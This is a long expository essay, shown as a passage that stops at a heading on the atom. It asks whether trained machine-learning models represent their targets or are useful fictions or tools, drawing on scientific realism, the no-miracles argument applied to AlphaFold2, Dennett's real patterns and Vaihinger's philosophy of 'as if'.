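# Machine-learning models as useful fictions, representations or tools: Vaihinger, Hacking and the limits of observational data

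## What a trained model is and what it would mean for it to represent something

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the recorded answers, so no one writes down the rule that leads from input to prediction. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, list protein folding, climate modelling, astronomy and materials science among the fields that now use such models, often with great accuracy. But a model can accurately predict how a protein will fold without anyone knowing whether it contains anything true about folding. Philosophers of science disagree about how to interpret this, and their positions date from earlier arguments about atoms and electrons.

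### Training

For example, a hospital might want to predict which pneumonia patients will recover within thirty days. For each past patient, it has a record $x$ (age, temperature, blood results, treatment) and an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not. The model is a function $f$ that takes a record and returns a number between 0 and 1. The person training it first chooses a loss function $L$, such as the squared difference, to measure how far a prediction is from the true outcome.

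Suppose there are three patients, with outcomes 1, 0 and 1, and that the model's present settings give 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16, and their average is 0.12. Other settings give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, for an average of about 0.05. Those settings are better, and training is the search for settings that are better still:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

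The average over $n$ past patients stands in for something the hospital cares about more, the loss it should expect on patients of the same sort in general. The philosopher Eamon Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes this quantity, the risk, as

$$R_P(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(\hat f(X), Y)]$$

where $P$ is the probability distribution from which the records and outcomes come.

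In a deep neural network, the kind of model at issue in most of this debate, the settings are weights on connections between simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Buijsman and Durán say that networks typically have millions of weights and that the largest have trillions. Anyone can inspect these numbers, but nobody can find a rule by reading them. In a physicist's equation, one symbol stands for temperature and another for pressure, but Buijsman and Durán note that a trained network has no explicit representation of physical quantities.

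The formula scores a function only on how well its predictions match the outcomes, not on whether it reaches them the way lungs and bacteria do. The records are also observational data, meaning that nobody assigned the conditions by experiment. Doctors decided who got which drug, for their own reasons, so how patients on a drug fared does not by itself show how a patient would fare if someone intervened to set the treatment.

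### Targets and idealisations

Philosophers use the word "target" for the part of the world that a model is about. The target of the hospital's model is recovery from pneumonia among patients like the hospital's own. Some models have no target. Physicists once built models of the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, but the ether does not exist.

Most models that have a target deliberately describe it falsely in some respect. A deliberate or tolerated falsehood of this kind is called an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model of motion on an ice rink that sets friction to zero, although real ice has a little. Philosophers call such distortions Galilean idealisations. Aristotelian idealisation is milder and only leaves things out, as when an astronomer tracks the positions of the planets and ignores all their other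 properties. The usual model of the solar system does both, since it ignores most facts about the planets and treats them as perfect spheres.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, distinguishes approximation from idealisation. We approximate when we say that the pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds to swing. We idealise when we reason about it using an imaginary pendulum, with a massless string and all its weight at a point, because a second system now stands in for the first. In the hospital case, a prediction of 0.7 may be a fair approximation to the rate at which such patients recover, but the low loss does not establish the further claim that the inside of the network amounts to a simplified patient.

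### One word, two questions

Machine-learning researchers usually use "representation" to mean a pattern of activity inside a network, while philosophers of science use it for the relation between a whole model and its target. Duede calls the first sense functional and the second relational. A functional representation is a mechanism that has identifiable effects on what a system does. A model represents a target in the relational sense when it stands for that target, so that facts about the model can serve as claims about the target. It helps to reserve "representation" for the relation and to call the pattern inside the network an "internal representation".

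A model can have either kind of representation without the other. A linear regression with one coefficient for age and one for temperature represents patients in the relational sense, but it has no hidden layers to search for internal representations. A network might contain patterns that carry information and drive its output even though no one has ever used it to stand for anything.

Duede worries that people move from one sense to the other without an argument. His example is a network that Dipendra Jha and colleagues built to predict the formation enthalpy of materials (the heat released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements). They examined the activity in its layers and found that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that such networks learn "essential domain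 knowledge". But the grouping is a finding about the network, and it would take a separate argument to show that the layers stand for chemical facts and that a chemist could learn chemistry by reading them.

### How a whole model stands for a target

An account of scientific representation has to explain how people reason from a model to its target. Engineers do this when they tow a small wooden hull through a tank to find out how a planned ship will move through water. Stipulation alone is not enough to make the hull a representation of the ship. Callender and Cohen hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) is that this stipulation gives nobody a way to learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker. The account also has to allow for inaccurate models, since a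 bad model of a ship still represents the ship.

The oldest answer is that a model represents its target by being similar to it, as a wooden model of a ship has the shape of the hull. But the ship is equally similar to the model and does not represent it. Similarity can also be accidental, as in Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, though the ant has not drawn him. Ronald Giere therefore added the user to the account. In his version, a scientist uses the model for some purpose and specifies the respects in which it resembles the target, which here include shape but not material.

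In another family of accounts, a model represents its target by sharing its structure. The match is exact, or an isomorphism, when the parts of the model pair off with the parts of the target and a relation holds among parts of the model exactly when a corresponding relation holds among their counterparts. This idea suits equations for the ship's motion, which do not look like the ship. Yet a swinging pendulum and a certain electric circuit obey the same equation, so structure alone cannot determine which of them the equation represents. And if representation required an exact match, a flawed set of equations would fail to represent the ship at all, rather than misrepresent it.

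Mauricio Suárez starts from what people do with models. For him, a model represents a target only if it points to that target and lets a user draw conclusions about it, even if those conclusions are false. In the ship example, the drag on a 1:100 hull is not a hundredth of the drag on the real one, so engineers need a complicated nonlinear rule to calculate one from the other. Suárez declines to give a general account of how users draw such conclusions, which critics find unsatisfying. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen include such a rule in their own account and call it a key.

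These accounts make it easy to say whether a trained network represents something. The hospital reads one input as age in years and the output as a chance of recovery, and it draws conclusions about patients. Duede argues from labels of this kind that deep learning models do represent their targets. This establishes little, because the labels apply only to the network's inputs and outputs. The dispute begins over how much of the network's interior corresponds to anything in the target, and Duede concludes that such models are at most highly idealised.

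### When a pattern inside a network counts as a representation

The functional question is trivial on the loosest reading of "represent". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels. At the lowest level, an internal state represents anything it depends on statistically, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is common in machine learning. The middle level requires information that is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that a later stage could readily use, or both. Signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them much further before that identity is easy to extract. The top level requires that the system actually use the state, so that it causally affects what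 happens next. A layer of the hospital's network that carried information about a patient's ward would not meet this requirement if every later layer ignored that information.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that loose use of the word "representation" has left it without explanatory value. Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if four conditions are met: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. Its owner uses it to navigate the streets but does nothing that concerns the ink, so the map represents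 only the streets.

A further requirement is that an internal representation must be capable of being wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases Harding's three criteria of 2023, which include this requirement alongside information and use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the difficulty behind it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. For example, a brain state might occur when its owner sees a dog, and sometimes also when the owner sees a horse in bad light. Given the same correlations, the state could mean "dog" and be mistaken about the horse, or it could mean "dog, or horse in bad light" and never be mistaken.

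The same trouble arises for a unit in the hospital's network that becomes active with severe infection and occasionally with dehydration. One influential reply is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the system has come to use the state for. In Nicholas Shea's version, that function can come from learning as well as evolution, which is why Landau and Keren think his account may apply to trained networks. They also think that settling such cases requires causal study of how later parts of a network use a state, not just measuring what the state correlates with.

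### What to believe about electrons

Even when a theory or model represents its target, philosophers disagree about how much of it to believe. Their debate has mostly been about things that no one can see, such as electrons.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, scientific realists hold that the world science studies exists independently of anyone's mind, that scientific claims about it are literally true or false, and that the best theories give knowledge of it, including its unobservable parts. On this view, electrons exist, and physicists' claims about their charge and mass are at least approximately true. Realists admit that they could be wrong about a given theory.

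An instrumentalist treats talk of electrons as a tool for predicting what people will observe. In the early twentieth century, some philosophers defended a strict form of this view, in which "electron" has no meaning of its own and might just mean "white streak in a cloud chamber" (a vessel of vapour in which particles leave visible trails). Their theory of meaning ran into difficulties they could not overcome. The word "instrumentalism" survives in a looser sense, for the view that theories and models are tools for prediction and action and need not be true. This looser sense is the one that matters for machine learning.

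Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), lies between the two. He agrees with the realist that talk of electrons should be taken literally and that the theory is either true or false. But he holds that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything observable, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. People can see the streak with the naked eye, so it is observable, but the electron is not, and someone who accepts the theory may remain agnostic about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* makes clear that this is a doctrine about the aim of science, so a constructive empiricist may still believe in electrons.

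Empirical adequacy is still a high standard. It requires a theory to be right about every actual observable event within its scope, past and future, recorded or not. A low loss on one hospital's records falls well short of that. The old dispute about unobservables also applies to the hospital's network. All parties can agree that the network predicts recovery, which is observable, and still disagree about whether anything in it corresponds to the bacteria and proteins behind recovery.

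### Four views of trained models

On the representational view, a successful trained model stands for its target and gets at least some of the target's workings approximately right. On the fictionalist view, which draws on the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, the model is an idealised fiction that its users know is false in certain ways but keep because it is useful to reason with. Instrumentalists regard it as a tool and judge it by how well it serves a purpose. A fourth view comes from Ian Hacking, who held that we may believe in an unobservable thing once we can use it to produce effects. On this view, a claim that something is real must be justified by intervention, and prediction alone is not enough. Vaihinger published his main work in 1911 and Hacking his in 1983. Neither wrote about trained networks; others have applied their ideas to machine learning.

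The views differ on what accurate prediction shows. If the hospital's network is right about nearly every new patient, a realist will want to explain that by something the network has captured about the disease, while an instrumentalist sees a good tool and no need for further explanation. They also differ on how much a model fitted to observational data can tell a doctor who wants to know what a change of treatment would do. Finally, they differ on what manipulation shows. Engineers can alter a pattern of activity inside a network and watch the output change as they expected. This may show that the pattern is a real internal representation, or only that it is a convenient means of controlling the output. Hacking's view makes that question pressing, and the other three lead to different answers.

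## The case that successful models represent the world

The main argument for thinking that successful models represent the world is older than machine learning. Theories about electrons predict many observations correctly, and a realist thinks this would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theories were wrong about electrons. Hilary Putnam made this argument in 1975, drawing on J. J. C. Smart's work from the 1960s. Philosophers call it the no-miracles argument because it holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least approximately true. The same reasoning extends naturally to a network that is right about nearly every new patient.

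### The argument for theories

*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) states the argument in terms of probability. The premises are that an approximately true theory will probably predict successfully, and that a theory which is not approximately true will probably fail. The conclusion is that a successful theory is probably approximately true.

The argument is invalid in this form. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed theories are approximately true, and that nine in ten of the approximately true theories succeed but only one in ten of the others does. Then 9 approximately true theories succeed, along with 99 of the other 990, so only about 8% of the successful theories are approximately true. Both premises hold, but the conclusion is false. The argument leaves out the base rate, which is the share of all theories that are approximately true.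 A realist cannot simply assume that this share is high, because anti-realists deny it.

Rowbottom and colleagues therefore adopt a repair by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, who estimate the base rate from the record of a whole field, such as mechanics. Let $h$ be the probability that an approximately true theory succeeds, $l$ the probability that any other theory succeeds, and $r$ the share of the field's theories that have succeeded. If $b$ is the base rate, then $r = hb + l(1-b)$, and so

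$$b = \frac{r - l}{h - l}, \qquad P(\text{approximately true} \mid \text{successful}) = \frac{hb}{r}$$

With $h = 0.9$, $l = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, the base rate is 0.25 and the probability that a successful theory is approximately true is 0.75. So the argument can work even in a field where most theories fail.

But the estimated base rate depends heavily on $l$, the rate at which false theories succeed. If false theories succeed three times in ten rather than one, the same record of success gives a base rate of zero. Nobody can measure $l$ directly, because that would require a list of theories that both sides agree are false, and the successful theories are the ones they disagree about.

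### The version for AI

Rowbottom and colleagues apply the argument to predictive AI systems used in science. Their premises are that a system that accurately represents its target will probably succeed and that one that does not will probably fail, given how often such systems succeed. They conclude that a successful system probably represents its target accurately. Three differences between a theory and a network make the argument difficult to apply to networks.

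Rowbottom and colleagues argue that truth is only one kind of accurate representation. A theory consists of statements, which can be true or false, whereas a network stores numbers. The network could still represent the world accurately, just as a map can correctly show that the Nile is 4,100 miles long without using a sentence.

Many accounts of representation also require someone who intends the model to stand for its target. Florian Boge, for instance, holds that without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that a state can be about something without anyone intending it to be. According to the leading naturalistic theories in psychology and the philosophy of mind, brain states get their content from their causes, structure or function, and network states could get theirs in the same way. Realists can't easily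 object, because they tend to believe successful scientific theories, including those of psychology.

The last difference is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network, but a theory alone does not yield predictions either. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted the position of an unseen planet in 1846, he used Newton's law of gravitation, estimates of the planets' masses, a model that treated planets as points, and several mathematical approximations. He also relied on the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets that is far from true in general. Astronomers still found Neptune. Rowbottom and colleagues infer that the no-miracles argument was always about the accuracy of the whole apparatus used to make predictions, and a network is such an apparatus.

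They conclude only that if the argument is sound for theories, it is also sound for AI. They do not argue that it is sound for either, and they note that an anti-realist could reverse the reasoning, taking the AI version to be absurd and concluding that the original argument fails.

The second premise is the weak point in the parallel. Newton's law has only one adjustable constant, so a badly wrong law would have little room to fit the observations. Training adjusts all of a network's millions of weights to improve its predictions. An inaccurate network may therefore succeed more often than an inaccurate theory, which would raise $l$, so someone could accept the argument for physics but reject it for networks. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), a sequel to the 2024 paper, argues only for "quasi-representations", things inside a system that would count as representations if they were about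 anything. It presents this weaker version as compatible with anti-realism and uses GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting, as its example.

### AlphaFold

The main example in the 2024 paper is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The shape matters because it indicates what the protein can do. At CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition that compares predictions with experimentally determined structures, AlphaFold2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the scale of a single atom.

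AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure in two stages. The first, called the Evoformer, compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, which tend to fold alike, and draws on templates from a database of known structures. It produces two tables of numbers, one with information about the sequence and its relatives, and the other with information about the likely shape, such as which parts of the chain lie close together. The second stage turns these tables into positions for the atoms and refines them repeatedly. The designers built some geometry into both stages, such as the rule that one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two combined.

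Rowbottom and colleagues find it natural to say that this system succeeds because it accurately represents proteins. They argue that if its structural hypotheses systematically broke the rules of geometry, the system would be far less likely to do so well. They admit that little is known about these hypotheses. DeepMind's researchers removed components one at a time to see how much performance fell, but this shows only roughly what each component contributes.

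There is a strong case that AlphaFold2's output represents a protein's shape, but a weak one that the network has captured how a chain of amino acids folds. The output is a set of atomic positions, and it represents the shape accurately when experiments confirm those positions. The resemblance between related proteins is a good clue to the final shape whatever forces produce it, so a system could get the shape right without containing anything about those forces. AlphaFold2 is also not a typical network, because its designers put so much knowledge of proteins into it. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that networks of a generic design do not meet the conditions for scientific representation, but that designs motivated by theory can.

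The accuracy also has limits. Half the competition's targets had errors larger than the median of 0.96. Many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or another molecule. AlphaFold2's input doesn't include those molecules, so its prediction can differ from the structure measured when the protein is bound. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, accepts DNA and small molecules as input.

### Selection

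Van Fraassen, the constructive empiricist, offered a different explanation of success in 1980. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories predict well, much as surviving animals are good at avoiding predators. This explanation doesn't require the theories to be true. It fits machine learning even better than it fits physics. Training lowers the prediction error and researchers keep the trained networks that do best, so it is no miracle that those networks predict well.

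Realists answer that selection explains why we hold a successful model but not why that model succeeds. Jarrett Leplin compares the finalists at Wimbledon. The stringency of the tournament explains why the finalists are great players, whoever they turn out to be, but to explain why these two people play so well we would mention their technique and fitness. Rowbottom and colleagues apply this to AlphaFold2. If an identical system had popped into existence on DeepMind's servers with no training history, it would predict just as well, so the explanation must lie in what the system is now like. The answer is strongest for new cases, because selection on old proteins guarantees a good fit only to those proteins, and success on proteins that played no part in training needs a further explanation.

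That something may be modest. Suppose the hospital tests its network on 1,000 patients whom it kept out of training, and the network is right about 900 of them. Ordinary sampling theory gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92% for its accuracy on further patients from the same population. The calculation assumes that the next patients will resemble the last ones, but it assumes nothing about lungs or bacteria. So to succeed on new patients, the network must follow a regularity that holds for old and new patients alike. This is more than selection alone provides, but the regularity could be a mere correlation. Experiments that test whether accurate predictors also learn the underlying law provide more direct evidence than the no-miracles argument can.

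### What a model can represent as a whole

In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) specify which regularity a well-trained model captures. They call a model elementwise representational if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the target. In Newton's model of two bodies, for instance, each mass has its own symbol, and so does the distance between the bodies.

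Their running example is a researcher who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills among Portuguese school students, whose grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line:

$$\text{predicted mathematics grade} = 10.46 + 0.77\,x$$

where $x$ is how far a student's grade in Portuguese lies above the average. Both numbers have a meaning. A student with an average grade in Portuguese should get about 10.46 in mathematics, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the recorded attributes of the students, and the mean squared error on held-out students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Part of that gain may come from the extra attributes rather than from the network. But no weight in the network has a meaning like that of 0.77, because its effect on the prediction depends on all the other weights.

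Some researchers hope to find such meanings by studying single units closely. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt this will work in general. One unit in an image network responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Some training methods are also designed to discourage the network from relying on single units. Freiesleben and colleagues propose instead that only the model as a whole represents its target, which they call holistic representationality.

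The whole model can stand for something definite because statistical theory shows what the best possible predictor would be. Suppose the loss is the squared difference. Fix a record $x$, write $\mu = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ for the average outcome among all cases with that record, and let $c$ be any prediction. Writing $Y - c$ as $(Y - \mu) + (\mu - c)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2 \mid X=x] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2 \mid X=x] + (\mu - c)^2$$

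The cross term, $2(\mu - c)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-\mu \mid X=x]$, is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when $c = \mu$. The best prediction for each record is therefore the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$.

Suppose that 70% of the hospital's patients with a certain record recover. A prediction of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while predicting 1 gives 0.30 and predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean. When the outcome is 0 or 1, this is the probability of recovery, so a network close to the optimum represents how the chance of recovery varies with the record. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the conditional median, and a network trained that way would represent something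 else.

A scientist can use this to learn about the target without opening the network. To find out how mathematics grades vary with grades in Portuguese, the researcher takes all the students with a given grade in Portuguese, averages the network's predictions for them, and repeats this for every grade. For the optimal predictor $m$, averaging over the other attributes gives the right answer exactly:

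$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}[\,m(X) \mid X_p\,]$$

where $X_p$ is the grade in Portuguese. With the actual network the answer is approximate. Freiesleben and colleagues find a clear relation for grades in Portuguese between 8 and 17. Outside that range there are few students, and the true value could be far from the estimate. Their confidence intervals also depend on an assumption that nobody can test, namely that the learning algorithm would find the optimal predictor on average over many training sets.

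This gives the realist a precise but limited claim. The conditional mean is a fact about the population of students, and the network can approximate it. But it describes an association, so a school cannot learn from it whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise grades in mathematics. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, goes further and argues that such systems can understand a target. In his sense, a system understands a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. He grants that this falls short of ideal scientific understanding, partly because the system's symbols do not correspond to the parts of the target.

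### From data to theory

In the 1980s, James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished between data, phenomena and theories, which gives one reason to doubt that a network could ever serve as a theory. When scientists measure the temperature at which lead melts, the data are their readings, which scatter. The phenomenon is that lead melts at 327.5 °C, even if no single reading is exactly that. Theories of how electrons bind atoms explain the melting point but not the individual readings, which depend on the thermometer and the room. Bogen and Woodward concluded that scientists do not reason directly from data to theories or back.

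In *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue that machine learning is a continual cycle in which a training procedure builds a model from data, the model predicts further data, and researchers revise or abandon it if the predictions fail. One of their cases is the network that won a 2017 competition to detect lung cancer from scans. Doctors had treated the size of a nodule as the main sign of malignancy. The network could tell malignant nodules from benign ones even when the two groups had matching sizes, and it stayed accurate on malignant nodules of 2 to 6 mm and benign ones of over 10 mm, so other features of the nodules must carry information about cancer.

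Norelli and colleagues hold that models of this kind can act as low-level theories, like Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, because they represent, generalise and explain. They concede that the cancer network is a black box and explains only in a minimal sense, since nobody can readily say which other features it uses. They claim more for a simpler model built from patients' smoking histories and reported symptoms, which identified chest pain as an important sign. They say this model would rightly lower the estimated risk if a patient had no chest pain. That is correct as a claim about prediction, but removing the pain with a painkiller would not remove the cancer.

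Their best case for treating a model as a theory is the causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability given its direct causes. Researchers have used algorithms to build such diagrams from tumour data and to divide breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms. But this is an elementwise model, because each arrow stands for a causal relation, and it relies on causal assumptions that an ordinary predictive network doesn't make. The example therefore does little to show that the interior of a predictive network amounts to a theory.

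### Real patterns

A realist can also lower the standard for calling something real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs exist, given that we predict each other's behaviour so well by attributing them. His answer, which he calls mild realism, rests on compression. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, and lets random noise flip some of them. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer if there is little noise, but with enough noise the list of exceptions becomes so long that the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every dot, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

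Prediction and compression are closely related, as Dennett shows with two gamblers. Jones bets on the next dot using a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a more complicated rule that makes fewer errors. Both get rich, and on Dennett's view both have found real patterns. He adds that success sometimes has a realist explanation. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the coast.

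The 2026 essay *Five Philosophy Papers Everyone Should Read* recommends Dennett's paper to people who work on AI. It concludes from the paper that if we predict a system better by assuming it behaves as if it had goals and beliefs, we may as well drop the "as if". Dennett does not draw this stronger conclusion himself, and he ends by declining to call his view either realism or instrumentalism.

Dennett's test is harder for the hospital's network to pass than it might seem. Suppose half of all patients recover, so that recording each outcome takes one bit. A network that gives the right outcome a probability of 0.9, and is right nine times in ten, reduces the average to about 0.47 bits. But describing a network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits, and the network would have to predict outcomes for about thirty million patients to save that many. Engineers can shrink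 the network, and Norelli and colleagues cite work in which pruning reduced a network to less than 10 to 20% of its original size with no loss of accuracy. Even so, the network may be good evidence that a short description exists without being a short description itself.

Dennett's standard also admits many patterns. James McAllister points out that data exhibit many patterns, while on Bogen and Woodward's account the world contains relatively few phenomena, so something must determine which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. The 2026 essay raises the related objection that the goals and beliefs might belong to the observer who makes the predictions rather than to the system. Dennett accepts part of this objection. He holds that Brown and Jones may disagree about which dots are pattern and which are noise, and that there need be no deeper fact to settle their disagreement.

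## Vaihinger's theory of useful fictions

Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933) gave useful ideas less credit than Dennett did. He held that science depends on assumptions that scientists know, or ought to know, to be false, and that their usefulness does not make them any truer. He wrote the core of his theory in 1876 but put it aside, partly to write a long commentary on Kant that helped him get a permanent post. He published the book in 1911 as *Die Philosophie des Als Ob* (*The Philosophy of "As If"*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger*, it had gone through at least ten editions by his death. Vaihinger was a liberal and a pacifist, and his reputation never fully recovered from the Nazi period.

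### Thought as an instrument

Vaihinger regarded the mind as an organ that, like the hand, evolved to keep its owner alive. An animal looking for food has to predict what will happen and how its own actions would change that, but it does not need an accurate picture of everything around it. Vaihinger concluded that the purpose of thought is to calculate events and act on them, and that our ideas are instruments for finding our way about the world rather than copies of it.

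Vaihinger applied this view even to ordinary objects. Podnieks (2021), in *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s*, quotes him at length saying that we have direct access only to sensations. In his view, thinking starts from sensations and ends in predictions of further sensations, and we construct much of what lies between. For example, we often sense a branching shape and a green colour together, and we suppose that there is a thing, a tree, that has both as attributes. Nobody has ever sensed the thing apart from its attributes, but supposing that it exists helps us keep track of which sensations go together and tell other people about them.

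One objection is that natural selection should favour accurate ideas, because an animal that is wrong about its surroundings tends to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Vaihinger would answer that the animal has to be right about the things that matter to it, and that a picture that is false in other respects may be easier to use. This is plausible for foraging but less so for physics, which few people need to survive. Vaihinger thought that a means often develops further than its purpose requires. That could explain why people do physics, but it does not show that physics must contain falsehoods. He supports that claim with examples, which a reader can accept without agreeing that we know only sensations.

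### Fictions and hypotheses

For Vaihinger, using a fiction means treating one thing as if it were another while knowing that it is not. Astronomers who calculate the pull between the sun and the earth treat each body as if all its mass were at a single point. They know that this conflicts with reality, since the earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres across. The assumption is also expedient, meaning that it serves a definite purpose, in this case making the calculation manageable. It drops out before the end, because the astronomers use their answer to predict the position of the earth itself. These are the marks of a fiction, and Vaihinger cared most about expediency, without which a fiction has no place in science. The requirement that users know the fiction is false is awkward to apply to a trained network, because its users often cannot say which parts of it are false.

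A hypothesis, by contrast, is an assumption put forward as possibly true. Vaihinger's example is the claim that human beings descend from lower mammals. Anyone who makes this claim believes that the ancestors really lived, that an observer at the time could have seen them, and that their remains may still turn up. Goethe's earlier idea of an animal archetype was only a fiction, though Vaihinger thought it had prepared the way for Darwin. Scientists verify a hypothesis by comparing it with experience, but they justify a fiction by its usefulness in their work. A single contrary fact can refute a hypothesis, but it does not count against a fiction, because nobody claimed that the fiction was true. Vaihinger likened forming a hypothesis to discovering a law of nature, and forming a fiction to inventing a machine.

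Vaihinger's distinction between hypotheses and fictions is less clear than it looks. He requires that a hypothesis could match some future perception, but Podnieks points out that nobody can go back to perceive an extinct ancestor. Vaihinger lets an imagined perception count instead. It is then hard to see why an imagined perception of something very small, such as an atom, should not count too.

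Vaihinger also divided fictions by what they conflict with. A semi-fiction conflicts only with reality. One example is the point-sized earth. Vaihinger thought Linnaeus's classification of plants by their stamens and pistils was another, because it ignores everything else about the plants. A full fiction also contradicts itself. His examples include the infinitesimals of the calculus and the free will that criminal law attributes to offenders. Podnieks reasonably rejects the Linnaean example. A classification with an exact rule contains no claim that a botanist could refute, so it can be more or less useful but not false.

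### Self-interest and the circle

Vaihinger read Adam Smith's economics as a semi-fiction in which people act only out of self-interest. To illustrate how such a fiction works with an example that is not Vaihinger's, suppose a loaf sells for £2.00 in a village and £2.60 in a nearby town, and carrying it there costs 20p. An economist assumes that every baker cares only about money, and so will take bread to town to earn an extra 40p a loaf. As bread leaves the village, the price rises there and falls in the town, until the gap is 20p and nobody gains by moving more.

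The assumption is false, since some bakers would rather serve their neighbours. But the gap still narrows to 20p as long as the other bakers have enough bread to move, so the error makes no difference to the result. If too few bakers are willing to go, the gap stays wider, and the economist has to correct the prediction by adding loyalty back in.

The infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than any positive number but not zero, is a full fiction. One of Vaihinger's favourite examples is to regard a circle as a polygon with infinitely many, infinitely short sides. Lines from the centre divide this polygon into triangles. Each triangle has one of the sides, $s_1, s_2, \dots$, as its base and the radius $r$ as its height. The area of a triangle is half its base times its height, and the sides add up to the circumference, $2\pi r$. The area of the circle is therefore

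$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} r s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} r s_2 + \dots = \tfrac{1}{2} r \times 2\pi r = \pi r^2$$

The answer is right even though the polygon is impossible. Its sides must have some length to add up to the circumference, but a straight side of any length cuts across the curve, so the figure is not a circle.

Vaihinger gave a chapter to what he called the method of opposite errors, in which two errors cancel. A circle of radius 1 cut into only six slices shows how this can happen. Each slice has an area of about 0.524, but the straight-sided triangle inside it has an area of only 0.433, so treating the slice as a triangle loses 0.091. The calculation also mismeasures the triangle. It takes the curved edge (1.047) as the base instead of the straight edge (1), and the radius (1) as the height instead of the triangle's true height (0.866). This second error adds back exactly the missing 0.091.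 The polygon drops out of the final formula, which contains only measurements of the circle.

### From fiction to dogma and back

The same idea can be a fiction for one person, a hypothesis for another and a dogma for a third. By a dogma, Vaihinger meant an idea that people accept without any doubt. He thought Smith had deliberately used self-interest as a fiction on which to build his system. Smith's followers took it for a hypothesis and then for a dogma, until some believed that people were bound to act selfishly. Vaihinger's explanation was that people find it a strain to keep using an idea without believing it, so they come to believe it. Doubt moves ideas in the opposite direction. Christian dogmas became hypotheses for philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and, on Vaihinger's reading, only fictions for Kant.

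Mauricio Suárez, in *Scientific Fictions as Rules of Inference*, describes a similar shift in the history of the ether. James Clerk Maxwell used mechanical models of the ether to develop his theory of electromagnetism, but he doubted that the ether existed. His successors at Cambridge professed to believe in it. The ether helped both Maxwell and his successors predict the results of experiments, so their calculations did not depend on believing in it.

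### The atom

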